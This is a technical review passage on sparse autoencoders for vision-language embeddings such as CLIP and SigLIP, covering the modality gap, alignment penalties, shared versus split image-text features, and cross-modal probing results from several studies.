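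The weight β has to be small. Dhimoïla and colleagues tried values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ and chose the largest that lowered R² by less than 0.05, which was about 10⁻⁴. Weaker penalties had almost no effect. Above 10⁻³, the SAE always learned some features that were active on every input. These features make all codes more alike, whether or not they are matched, so they reduce the penalty without encoding any content. The researchers list this sensitivity to β as a limitation.

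### A check with known features

The method was first tested on artificial embeddings built from known features, because CLIP's true features are unknown. Each embedding combined about 20 features, and the similarities between embeddings resembled those between CLIP embeddings of LAION data. In one version, each shared concept had nearly the same direction in both modalities, while in the other its image and text directions differed.

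They scored each SAE in two ways. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the learned directions would have to move to coincide with the true ones. For matching accuracy, they paired each learned feature with a true one and averaged the cosine between the paired features' activation patterns, so a perfect score is 1.

| Artificial data | SAE | Distance from true directions | Matching accuracy |
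|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction in both modalities | Ordinary | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Same direction in both modalities | Aligned | 0.184 | 0.52 |
| Different directions | Ordinary | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different directions | Aligned | 0.185 | 0.81 |

All four SAEs had an R² of at least 0.99, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right features. When shared directions existed, the ordinary SAE missed them and learned spurious unimodal features instead. The aligned SAE did much better, but its matching accuracy of 0.52 was still well below the 0.8 that both SAEs reached on the other data.

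Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the penalty doesn't invent shared features where none exist. Their evidence comes from one setting of the difference between image and text directions, and it doesn't show what happens when the two directions are close but not identical. That matters if a concept can have two directions. The SAEs also had the same number of features and the same sparsity as the artificial data, an advantage nobody has with real embeddings.

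### Probing accuracy

For real embeddings, Dhimoïla and colleagues combined the modality accuracies of all features into one number, called probing accuracy. They specify several details that the 2025 paper left open. They use equal numbers of images and texts, subtract the overall average embedding, project each embedding onto the feature's direction, and classify it by whether the result is above zero.

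The score for each feature depends on its modality score:

- An image-only feature scores its accuracy at predicting "image" for projections above zero.
- A text-only feature scores its accuracy at predicting "text" for projections above zero.
- A bimodal feature scores 1 − 2 × (a − 0.5), where a is its accuracy with whichever side works better.

A bimodal feature therefore scores 1 if its classification accuracy is at chance, 0.5 if it is 0.75, and 0 if it is perfect. Probing accuracy is the average of these scores, weighted by energy.

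Grouping the features doesn't guarantee the result, because the groups are based on the features' activations, while the classifiers use their directions. A unimodal feature can still fail by classifying for the opposite modality, as many did in the ordinary SAEs. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that this almost completely disappeared in the aligned SAEs.

However, the method itself accounts for part of a high score. Matching pursuit detects features by their decoder directions, so a strong feature that is active on nearly every text and no image will necessarily classify well. The groups of near-identical unimodal features described earlier come close to this pattern, so each of their directions separates the modalities even if that copy is rarely active. Weighting by energy makes these features count heavily toward the score.

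Under the assumptions used earlier for CLIP, a random direction has an average modality accuracy of 0.67, so it would score about 0.65 as a bimodal feature. The average cosines that Liang and colleagues measured on COCO imply that about half of a CLIP embedding's squared length lies along the average embedding of its modality. If features for those averages held half the energy and scored 1, and random directions counted as bimodal held the other half, probing accuracy would be roughly ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65 ≈ 0.83. The ordinary SAE for CLIP scored 0.847.

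Sorting features into unimodal and bimodal groups can also raise the score when the penalty changes how the SAE uses its features. A feature with an accuracy of 0.6 scores 0.6 as a unimodal feature that points the right way, but 0.8 as a bimodal one. Any feature with an accuracy below two thirds likewise scores higher as bimodal. The penalty encourages features to activate for both modalities, so it could move some into the bimodal group and raise probing accuracy without any feature becoming a better or worse classifier. Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that features are active too rarely for the penalty to push their accuracies towards 0.5, but this doesn't address the effect of sorting. They report only the combined score and a plot of individual features, without the separate averages for unimodal and bimodal features that would show how much of the gain comes from each group.

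The target for unimodal features is also questionable because it counts the near-chance accuracy of rare image features as a failure. This has a small effect on the average, since rare features usually have little energy.

Probing accuracy, like the accuracies and modality scores it is calculated from, doesn't depend on which caption belongs to which image. A high value therefore shows that features used for both modalities tend to be poor modality classifiers, but it doesn't show that they mean the same thing in both.

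### Results on six models

The other measures do test for shared content, at least in part. The alignment ratio divides the total bridge score for pairs of features that include at least one bimodal feature by the total for pairs of two unimodal features. The last measure is the recall lost by deleting all unimodal features, where recall is the share of images and captions whose partner ranks first in a batch of 256.

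Each cell gives the value for the ordinary SAE, then the aligned one:

| Model | Probing accuracy | Alignment ratio | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.847 → 0.915 | 0.327 → 4.232 | 0.224 → 0.125 |
| CLIP-L | 0.843 → 0.868 | 1.566 → 4.086 | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.849 → 0.880 | 4.072 → 16.02 | 0.037 → 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.845 → 0.873 | 8.737 → 16.58 | 0.001 → 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.897 → 0.899 | 1.370 → 2.182 | 0.023 → 0.006 |
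| SigLIP2 | 0.886 → 0.903 | 0.713 → 1.475 | 0.007 → −0.006 |

The direction of change is consistent, and reconstruction hardly suffered. The largest drop in R² was from 0.859 to 0.837, for CLIP. The text overstates some of the results, however. Dhimoïla and colleagues write that the alignment ratio rises by more than an order of magnitude across models, but it does so only for CLIP, where it rises 13-fold. For the others, it rises between 1.6-fold and 3.9-fold. The gain in probing accuracy for SigLIP is 0.002, and they give no margin of error.

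The paper also describes alignment as almost entirely driven by bimodal features. OpenCLIP's ratio of 16 means that pairs with at least one bimodal feature account for 94% of the total bridge score, but for SigLIP2 the share is only 60%. A ratio well above 1 can arise by chance, because a pair counts even if only one of its features is bimodal. If half the features were bimodal and every pair had the same bridge score, pairs with a bimodal feature would account for three quarters of the total, giving a ratio of 3. The penalty makes more features bimodal, so it also raises the ratio expected by chance.

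A fourth measure compares the image and text energy distributions as a whole. It finds the way to turn one into the other with the least total movement, where the distance between two features is larger the more their directions differ. It then compares the bimodal features' share of the resulting alignment with their share of energy. This measure favours bimodal features by design, because energy that stays on the same feature adds nothing to the total, and only features with energy in both modalities can keep much of it in place. The aligned SAEs scored higher on all six models, but the score more than doubled only for SigLIP and SigLIP2.

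The choice of ordinary SAE matters too. The main comparison uses matching pursuit without the penalty, which did worse on CLIP than several standard SAEs:

| SAE for CLIP | R² | Probing accuracy | Alignment ratio | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| BatchTopK | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Matching pursuit with penalty | 0.84 | 0.92 | 4.23 | 0.12 |

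The standard SAEs lost less recall than the aligned one but reconstructed the embeddings less well. With eight times as many features and 50 active per embedding, BatchTopK had an alignment ratio of 2.71, about the same as the aligned SAE's 2.69. In that setting, the penalty's clearest advantage over BatchTopK was in probing accuracy, the measure that doesn't test for shared meaning.

The penalty didn't make the features more reproducible either, although Dhimoïla and colleagues introduced iso-energy partly to guide training towards more stable solutions. The average distance between CLIP SAEs trained with different random seeds was 0.22 with the penalty and 0.15 without it.

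### Removing the unimodal features

Deleting features tests what they do more directly than measuring their directions does. Dhimoïla and colleagues encoded each embedding with the aligned SAE, set the activations of all unimodal features to zero, and rebuilt the embedding from the remaining features. If unimodal features hold only information about modality, removing them should close the modality gap without harming retrieval.

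To measure the gap, they took the distance from every image and caption to its tenth-nearest image. They then looked for the threshold on this distance that best told captions from images. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean that captions lie among the images just as other images do. On CLIP, this measure picks up differences that a linear classifier misses:

| Operation | Distance between averages | Linear classifier | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
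|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtract each modality's average | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Delete the projection on the modality direction | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Delete the unimodal features | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

After subtracting each modality's average, no linear classifier could tell images from text, but a classifier using the distance to the nearest images still identified the modality 99% of the time. Deleting unimodal features came much closer to merging the two groups, but accuracy was still 0.63, which is above chance. The claim that unimodal features fully explain the gap is therefore too strong.

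Closing the gap is of little use if doing so also removes the content. Dhimoïla and colleagues say in their abstract that removing unimodal features doesn't harm performance, which is nearly true for five of the six models on LAION, where recall changed by two points or less. CLIP's recall fell by about 12 points, from 0.88 to 0.76. On COCO, which the SAEs had not trained on, all six models lost between 3 and 10 points. Subtracting the averages instead raised recall slightly on both datasets, but left the two groups easy to tell apart. On ImageNet, removing the unimodal features barely changed average accuracy.

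The researchers offer a proof that removing modality information need not change a ranking. If the modality part of a query has the same dot product with every candidate, it adds the same amount to every score. This happens when the visual and textual parts are at right angles to each other. However, the proof covers edits only to the query, and the experiment also edits the candidates. Cosine similarity then divides each candidate by its new length, which can change the ranking. Sharma and Saxena found that this kind of rescaling caused much of the damage when they deleted a modality direction.

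Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that these comparisons all start from the SAE's reconstructions. Before any features were deleted, recall on LAION had already fallen from 0.97 with CLIP's original embeddings to 0.88 with the reconstructions, and accuracy on ImageNet had fallen from 0.60 to 0.35. The results therefore describe the part of the embedding that 20 features can capture, and the rest could also contain shared or modality-specific information.

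The final experiment uses text to edit image embeddings. The task in FashionIQ, a dataset of clothing photographs, is to take one picture and a description of a change, such as "is not red but blue", and find the picture that fits. The usual method adds the text embedding to the image embedding. Adding only the text's bimodal features improved recall on all six models, but by at most 0.018, and by 0.002 for CLIP. It had a larger effect on how easily the edited embeddings could be distinguished from those of real images. A threshold on the nearest-neighbour measure distinguished ordinary edits from real images with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.99. The accuracy for edits with bimodal features was 0.61 to 0.77, although the paper gives CLIP's value as 0.77 in one place and 0.63 in another.

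### Shared features or linked pairs

Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed that pairs of unimodal features connect images and text. Dhimoïla and colleagues reject this and say that the shared information is in features that both modalities use. Each group's conclusion fits the way it trained its SAEs.

The 2025 SAEs were trained only to reconstruct embeddings. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee et al.) proves that for very sparse codes this objective favours separate image and text features whenever a concept's image and text directions differ and the SAE has room for both. The limit of five active features per embedding probably strengthened this effect, because a single feature for "dog in a photograph" uses one of the five places, whereas a shared "dog" feature and a "photograph" feature use two. The 2026 SAEs allowed 20 active features and were trained with a penalty that encourages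 features to activate on both an image and its caption. Finding more shared features under that penalty is weak evidence that the model itself is organised around them.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, prove that if matched embeddings have positive similarity and a split set of features reconstructs them, another set exists in which the codes of every matched pair overlap. They conclude that the split is partly a product of training on reconstruction alone. But their theorem allows one extra feature for every pair in the dataset, and each extra feature might serve only a single picture and its caption. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a small set of reusable concepts would be enough.

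The SAEs trained without the penalty provide better evidence because their training didn't reward shared features. When Dhimoïla and colleagues deleted every unimodal feature from their ordinary matching pursuit SAEs, five of the six models lost less than four points of recall. A BatchTopK SAE for CLIP with 4,096 features, the same type and size as in 2025, lost about five points. If linked unimodal pairs accounted for most of the alignment, deleting all of them should have lowered recall far more. This favours shared features, at least when 20 features are active and the task is to pick one caption out of 256. The exception is CLIP's ordinary matching pursuit SAE, which lost 22 points, and the researchers accept that some of its unimodal features carried shared information.

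The comparison with the 2025 study is indirect because the two teams used different data and sparsity. Dhimoïla and colleagues also note that they tested only dual encoders, so their results don't show what happens in AIMv2, the autoregressive model in the earlier study.

Lee and colleagues independently tested the penalty on CLIP and found no benefit. They matched images with captions by comparing SAE codes directly, without rebuilding the embeddings. The right caption came first for 6.1% of COCO images with an ordinary SAE and 4.7% with the iso-energy penalty. The penalty result varied by 1.9 points across three runs, so the drop may be due to chance. Their SAEs apparently used TopK selection, in which case they tested the penalty without matching pursuit.

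## One concept with different directions for images and text

An alignment penalty encourages an SAE to use the same features for an image and its caption. This does no harm if their shared concept has the same direction in both modalities, but Lee and colleagues argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that it often doesn't. They found that image and text features that seem to represent the same concept can have very different directions. If so, a feature can classify modality almost perfectly even though another feature has the same meaning in the other modality.

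### Comparing the directions

Lee and colleagues trained two SAEs for each model, one on image embeddings and one on text embeddings, so that neither modality could influence the other's features. They used COCO and four models: CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP, a model of the same type from Meta. Each SAE had 8,192 features, with eight active per embedding.

To match image features with text features, they correlated each image feature's activation on photographs with each text feature's activation on the matching captions. Unlike the bridge score, a correlation accounts for features that activate together by coincidence. They took a high correlation as a sign that two features stood for the same concept, then measured the cosine distance between the features' directions, which is 1 minus the cosine: 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles.

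Pairs with higher correlations tended to be closer together, but their distances didn't approach zero. Even among pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more, the distances centred on a positive value in all four models and in larger versions of them. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, which is an angle of about 55°. The image and text features for policemen had a distance of 0.50, or 60°.

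These distances probably overstate the difference. Even between SAEs trained with different random seeds, the matched high-energy features in the 2025 experiment were 0.08 apart on average, and rarer ones were much further apart. Lee and colleagues don't report the distance between two SAEs trained on the same modality, which would show how much of the 0.42 is noise. Features can also activate together without meaning the same thing. Photographs of baseball usually contain a playing field, so an image feature for playing fields would correlate with a text feature for the word "baseball". The researchers acknowledge that co-activation may be a less accurate guide when images and captions match poorly.

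They also prove that if the average cosine between matched images and captions is below 1, at least one concept must have different directions for images and text. They reason that if every concept had a single direction, each caption would have the same embedding as its image. But this assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. If a caption didn't mention the sky in a photograph, their embeddings would differ even if every concept had a single direction. The concept with two directions could also be something present in every input, such as the offset between the two modalities, in which case "baseball" could still have a single direction.

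They tentatively suggest that the directions differ because contrastive training aligns common concepts better than rare ones. Training raises the dot product between matched embeddings. When few concepts are active at once, each concept contributes roughly the cosine between its image and text directions multiplied by its average squared activation. That average is small for a rare concept, so aligning its directions raises the total very little. They don't test whether the two directions are further apart for rarer concepts.

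### Why an SAE splits the concept

Suppose an embedding contains only one concept and the SAE may use only one feature to reconstruct it. Separate features for the concept's image and text directions reconstruct both modalities perfectly. A single shared feature does best when it points halfway between the two directions, but still misses (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length in each modality, where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. For the baseball pair, that is 21%.

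Lee and colleagues extend this to any number of concepts in their Corollary 1, which is the basis for the earlier point that training for reconstruction favours separate features. The corollary holds when codes are extremely sparse and the SAE has at least twice as many features as concepts, so that every image direction and every text direction can have its own feature.

An SAE with too few features has to merge some directions. In the simplest case, merging two equally strong directions adds an error proportional to their cosine distance, so the SAE merges whichever directions are closest, regardless of meaning. For example, suppose the directions for photographs of dogs and photographs of wolves are 40° apart, while those for photographs of dogs and sentences about dogs are 55° apart. An SAE that is one feature short would merge the two photograph directions. A small SAE therefore won't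 reliably learn features shared by images and text.

The proofs assume that hardly any embedding contains more than one concept. Lee and colleagues ran experiments on artificial embeddings with about 15 active concepts each, where they knew the true directions. When a concept's image and text directions were close but not identical, an SAE trained on both modalities tended to merge them, even though it had 8,192 features for only 3,072 directions. So at this sparsity, having enough features doesn't guarantee that the SAE will keep the two directions separate. Merging them made both the reconstructions and the recovered directions less accurate. Dhimoïla and colleagues' artificial data didn't include concepts with close but different directions. When the directions were identical, Lee and colleagues' SAE trained on both modalities did better than two separate ones.

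An alignment penalty can force a merger that reconstruction alone would avoid. For a version of the iso-energy penalty, Lee and colleagues prove that nothing changes until its weight reaches

2(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Above that weight, the two features merge into the halfway direction, with the reconstruction loss already described. For the baseball pair, the threshold is 0.53. This isn't comparable to the weight of about 10⁻⁴ that Dhimoïla and colleagues used, because the proof multiplies the two codes, whereas their penalty takes the cosine between them. But the tradeoff also appeared in the artificial data. When the directions were 0.5 apart, a stronger penalty made matched codes more alike and the recovered directions less accurate.

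### Matching features after training

Lee and colleagues avoid this tradeoff by leaving the directions unchanged. They train separate SAEs as before, match the features one to one by applying the Hungarian algorithm to their correlations, and renumber the text features so that matched features have the same number.

They tested this on CLIP with SAEs trained on CC3M, a web collection of about 2.8 million image-caption pairs. All methods had the same total number of SAE parameters. The retrieval columns show how often the correct match came first when they compared COCO images and captions by their codes alone:

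| SAE | Reconstruction error | Finding the caption | Finding the image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| With iso-energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| With group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

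Matching more than doubled the best retrieval results of the other methods, but the group-sparse penalty did best at classification with every model tested. On the larger versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP, even the ordinary SAE for both modalities classified ImageNet photographs better than the matched SAEs (38.9% versus 35.9% and 50.9% versus 42.4%, respectively). The retrieval advantage also nearly disappeared on the larger OpenCLIP model, where the matched SAEs found the right caption 27.4% of the time and the ordinary SAE 26.5%. Even if two directions per concept describe these embeddings more accurately, the resulting codes aren't better for every task.

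The researchers also tested whether matched features could edit images. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, they found the text feature most associated with captions mentioning the object. They added the image direction matched to that feature to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object, then retrieved the nearest images. These contained the object more reliably than images retrieved using the other methods. This is better evidence of shared meaning than the correlations, because a feature chosen from captions alone was matched to an image direction that moves photographs' embeddings towards the same object.

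### One shared feature and a remainder

Kaushik and colleagues treat the split as a defect of the dictionary, their term for the set of feature directions. They call a dictionary modality-split if the code of an image never shares an active feature with the code of a text. Real SAEs are less extreme. When the researchers trained an ordinary SAE on CLIP embeddings of COCO, 5,364 of its 8,192 features activated for both modalities in a test on 10,000 pairs. A feature counts here if it activates for just one image and one caption, so the result is consistent with the 2025 finding that most energy belongs to unimodal features.

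Their proof that a split dictionary can be improved works on one matched pair at a time:

1. The image and text embeddings have a positive dot product, but their codes use different features. At least one of the image's features must therefore have a positive cosine with one of the text's features.
2. Divide that text feature's direction into a part along the image feature and a remainder at right angles to it. Add the remainder to the dictionary as a new feature.
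3. Rewrite the text's code using the image feature and the remainder. The image and the text now share a feature, and the text uses at most one more feature than before.

Applied to the baseball pair, this gives

text direction = 0.58 × image direction + 0.81 × remainder

The two papers can therefore describe the same geometry, including the 55° angle, in different ways. Lee and colleagues describe baseball as having one feature for images and another for text. The proof replaces these with a shared baseball feature and an extra feature for whatever is specific to the text.

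To encourage shared features in training, Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse penalty. For each feature, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared activations on the image and the caption, and it then adds up the results over all features. If the image and the caption activate different features at strength 1, the penalty is 2. If they activate the same feature, it is √2, or about 1.41. A second change hides the same randomly chosen features from both inputs during training, so that the selection rule has to choose from the same remaining set. The table compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained with both changes, by the number of features that activated:

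| Model and training data | SAE | For one modality only | For both | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | Ordinary | 2,770 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP, COCO | Group-sparse, masked | 1,238 | 6,909 | 45 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | Ordinary | 3,824 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP2, CC3M | Group-sparse, masked | 3,441 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| AIMv2, CC3M | Ordinary | 463 | 2,152 | 9,673 |
| AIMv2, CC3M | Group-sparse, masked | 401 | 3,910 | 7,977 |

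The training changes increased the number of bimodal features in all three cases, but the number of unimodal features fell substantially only for CLIP. For SigLIP2 and AIMv2, the number of unimodal features stayed about the same, and almost all of the increase in bimodal features came from a drop in the number of features that were never active.

Classification from the codes also improved. For CLIP with SAEs trained on CC3M, ImageNet accuracy rose from 30.3% to 37.3%, compared with 68.6% for CLIP's own embeddings. Part of the gain might come from the new SAE's separate biases for images and text rather than from the penalty. These biases can account for the offset between the two modalities, while the ordinary SAE, as the paper defines it, has only one bias.

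*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into the contrastive training of the vision-language model itself, which keeps the model's features multimodal. This shows that a model can be trained to have shared features, but not that existing models have them.

### The same meaning at accuracies of 0.5 and 1

We can now work out what the classifier test would make of the baseball pair. The following calculation is original and uses the running example, with a gap of 0.82 and a spread of 0.03. Each of the two features is about 27° from the direction halfway between them. Assume that this halfway direction is at right angles to the modality direction. Each feature then has a second component of length 0.46, and these components point in opposite directions. The accuracy of both features depends on where the second component points:

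| Angle between the second component and the modality direction | Modality accuracy of both features |
|---|---|
| 0° | almost 1 |
| 78° | 0.89 |
| 84° | 0.73 |
| 90° | 0.50 |

In the top row, the image and text averages are 0.38 apart on each feature, or more than 12 standard deviations. Images have higher projections on the image feature, and texts on the text feature. In the bottom row, the averages are equal, so both features score 0.5 if the distributions also have the same spread and shape. In every row, the distance between the features is 0.42 and both represent baseball, so high accuracy doesn't show that the features lack a shared meaning. Someone who kept only near-chance features as candidates would keep the bottom row's pair and discard the top row's.

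Lee and colleagues don't report how much of the difference between matched features lies along the modality direction, but Chowers and colleagues found that, in several models and datasets, this direction is nearly at right angles to the way embeddings vary within each modality. An SAE trained on one modality can represent the average embedding with its bias and the variation around that average with its features. Its features would then tend towards the lower rows, although a deviation of a few degrees from a right angle is enough to raise the accuracy well above chance.

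Images and text need different offsets, which a single bias can't supply, so an SAE trained on both modalities with one bias has to use some of its features to supply them. If only five features are active per embedding, as in the 2025 experiment, it may be efficient for an image feature for baseball to also supply part of the image offset. This would push features with obvious content towards the top row and could explain how a feature such as "red" might classify modality well.

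Merging the two features can change their modality accuracy without changing their meaning. In the top row, the halfway direction has no component along the modality direction, because the two features' opposite components cancel. A penalty that merges the features would therefore turn two nearly perfect modality classifiers into one bimodal feature with an accuracy of 0.5. The rewriting in Kaushik and colleagues' proof instead keeps the image feature's direction and lets captions use it too, so the feature goes from unimodal to bimodal while its modality accuracy stays the same.

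### What captions leave out

A feature with exactly the same direction and meaning in both modalities can still predict modality, because photographs and captions differ in content. A photograph shows everything in front of the camera, while a caption mentions only what its writer found worth saying. Suppose a concept appears in a share q of photographs, and captions mention it in a share r of those cases and never otherwise. If a feature detects the concept perfectly in both modalities, its accuracy as a modality classifier is

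½ + ½ × q × (1 − r)

In the earlier sky example, 40% of photographs show sky and 4% of captions mention it, so q is 0.4, r is 0.1, and the accuracy is 0.68. For dogs, q is 0.02 and r is 0.9, so the accuracy is 0.501. If 95% of photographs show a background and 5% of captions mention it, a "background" feature scores 0.95, even though its definition doesn't refer to modality.

The modality direction also partly reflects content in this way. If sky adds 0.3 to an embedding along the "sky" feature's direction, the image and text averages differ by 0.3 × 0.36 ≈ 0.11 along that direction. This alone would put the feature at about 82° to the modality direction, rather than 90°.

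Schrodi and colleagues attribute the modality gap itself to this difference in content, or information imbalance. They argue that it limits how closely an image and its caption can match, so training can lower the loss further only by pushing mismatched images and texts apart, which also separates the modalities. They tested this with pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. The gap shrank as the captions included more attributes, and when the captions were complete, training closed even a large initial gap. On real web data, cutting captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

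Information imbalance is probably not the whole cause, since Fahim and colleagues found that separation arose even between two copies of the same images. Chowers and colleagues also showed that, for two images and one caption that fits both, the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. But their example contains no other captions to push away, so it leaves out much of the mechanism that Schrodi and colleagues describe. The problem for the classifier test arises whenever images and captions differ in how often they contain a concept, whatever causes the gap.

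Schrodi and colleagues also note that captions usually name the main object in a picture but only a few of its attributes. In the captions of LAION-2B, a large web dataset, attribute words are more common than object words overall, but a caption is less likely to mention any particular attribute of a picture than its main object. In the formula, r is therefore lower for attributes and backgrounds, so features for them should classify modality better than features for objects that are equally common in photographs.

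Restricting the comparison to photographs that show a concept and captions that mention it would separate this effect from a difference in direction. Accuracy would fall from 0.68 to 0.5 on the shared "sky" feature. It would stay close to 1 on the baseball features in the top row of the table, because photographs and captions of the same game would still lie on opposite sides of the gap.

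## Tests that look for shared meaning directly

A feature can score near chance on the modality test because it represents dogs in both pictures and sentences, because its content is rare, or because it has no content. To show shared meaning, the same direction must separate inputs about dogs from other inputs, both among photographs and among captions. This test requires labels for content as well as modality.

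### Cross-modal transfer

Cross-modal transfer tests whether a classifier fitted in one modality still works in the other. For one feature and the concept "dog", it goes as follows:

1. Label photographs and captions as "dog" or "no dog" without using the feature's own activations.
2. Project the photographs onto the feature, and find the threshold and side that best separate "dog" from "no dog".
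3. Apply the same threshold and side to captions of other photographs.
4. Repeat in reverse, fitting on captions and testing on photographs.
5. Compare each result with the accuracy of a threshold fitted and tested within the modality of the test set.

The comparison in step 5 helps explain why a threshold fitted on photographs fails on captions. If a threshold fitted on captions also performs at chance on captions, no threshold on this feature separates captions about dogs from other captions. If it performs well, the feature carries the information, but the threshold fitted on photographs, or the side of it that counts as "dog", is wrong for captions.

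The feature described earlier, which fires equally for pictures of dogs and sentences about buses, fails this test because the threshold set on photographs labels captions about buses "dog" and captions about dogs "no dog".

A constant offset between the modalities can also make a good feature fail. In an invented example, projections average 0.30 for photographs with dogs and 0.20 for other photographs, but 0.15 for captions about dogs and 0.05 for other captions. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.03, and accuracy gives equal weight to inputs with and without dogs. The best threshold for photographs is 0.25, with an accuracy of 0.95. Nearly all captions fall below that threshold, so its accuracy on captions is 0.50. Yet the feature separates dog inputs from the others equally well in both modalities, with an AUC of 0.99 in each.

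One solution is to report the AUC in each modality, with the same side counted as "dog" in both. Another is to subtract each modality's average first. *TextME* (2026) uses this correction to apply networks trained only on text to other kinds of input. But the averages also depend on how common the concept is. If half the photographs and a tenth of the captions involve dogs, the averages are 0.25 and 0.06. After subtraction, the photographs' threshold is 0 and captions without dogs average −0.01, so 37% of those captions are misclassified as being about dogs. Accuracy on captions, still weighting those with and without dogs equally, is 0.81 instead of 0.95, while the AUC is still 0.99.

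### How well classifiers transfer in practice

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings of COCO photographs to predict which of 80 kinds of object each one contained. They then applied it unchanged to captions. Their F1 score combines the share of predicted objects that are correct with the share of actual objects found. Averaged over the 80 kinds, it was:

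| Classifier | F1 on photographs | F1 on captions |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Trained on photographs | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Trained after subtracting each modality's average | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Subtracting the averages removed more than half of the loss in transfer. Some of the rest is probably because the labels describe the photographs, and captions leave out some labelled objects. Zhang and colleagues also report that predictions for photographs and captions agreed 96% of the time, but this is weak evidence, since a classifier with random weights reached 86%.

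Under idealised conditions, a linear classifier trained on photograph embeddings provably transfers perfectly to caption embeddings. The main conditions are that every photograph's embedding differs from its caption's by the same vector and that this vector is at right angles to all the photograph embeddings. Weight along that vector can't improve the classifier's fit to the photographs, so the usual penalty on large weights reduces it to zero. On COCO, the difference between the average image and text embeddings was nearly the same for every kind of object, with an average cosine of 0.94 to the overall difference. For individual pairs, the cosine was only 0.70, so about half of the squared distance between a typical photograph and its caption lies in other directions.

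The proof doesn't cover SAE features, because nothing in SAE training removes their component along the modality direction. In the running example, a feature at 84.6° to that direction has image and text averages 2.6 standard deviations apart, so a threshold set on one modality works badly on the other. Rankings or centred embeddings therefore test a fixed feature more fairly.

Classifiers can also work well within each modality but not transfer between them at all. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) rendered the names of 143 kinds of object as images in various fonts and sizes. They passed these through the same image encoders as photographs of the objects, which removes the confound of separate encoders. They trained a classifier on photographs and tested it on word images, did the reverse, and averaged the two accuracies.

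In a CLIP model with about a billion parameters, recognition of photographs improved sharply from 40% of the way through the network and recognition of words from 60%, but transfer between them improved noticeably only after 90%. DINO and MAE models of similar size, which learn from images without captions, recognised both photographs and words well, but transfer stayed near chance in every layer. A constant offset between photographs and words could alone cause such a failure, but ranking words by their similarity to a photograph, which is less sensitive to such an offset, also stayed near chance. A DINO model with seven billion parameters, trained on four times as many images, did show some transfer, so captions are not strictly necessary for it.

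Withholding a concept when joining the two modalities makes the test harder. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes connecting an image classifier to a language model without image-text pairs for certain concepts, such as zebras. Each part could recognise a zebra on its own, but the combined model failed to connect the picture with the word.

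### Information that matching does not use

"An orange square and a blue triangle" contains the same words as "a blue square and an orange triangle". To tell them apart, a model must bind each colour to the right shape. CLIP often fails at this when matching images with captions, so researchers have described it as a bag-of-words model, one that detects the concepts but not how they combine.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally*, tested whether the information is missing from the embeddings or merely unused in matching. They used three artificial datasets of scenes with two objects. CLEVR contains simple coloured shapes, and PUG:SPAR contains animals whose attributes depend on their position, which a classifier could exploit. In their own version, PUG:SPARE, attributes no longer depend on position. For each object,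 they trained one linear probe on images and another on text to predict its attribute, such as the colour of the cube. Separately, they had CLIP choose between each image's correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, where guessing gives 0.50:

| Dataset | Image probes | Text probes | Guessing for probes | CLIP choosing a caption | CLIP with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
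| PUG:SPAR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Guessing rates are too low a baseline for the probes, because an embedding that revealed only which two colours were present would let a probe guess the cube's colour correctly half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues checked this by training encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. The evidence for binding in CLIP is therefore the margin by which its probes exceed these figures, which is wide for images but narrower for text.

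Another experiment supports the result for images. The researchers hid a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so that neither its colour nor its shape was unique. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings detected the sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, but matching the images with captions did no better than chance.

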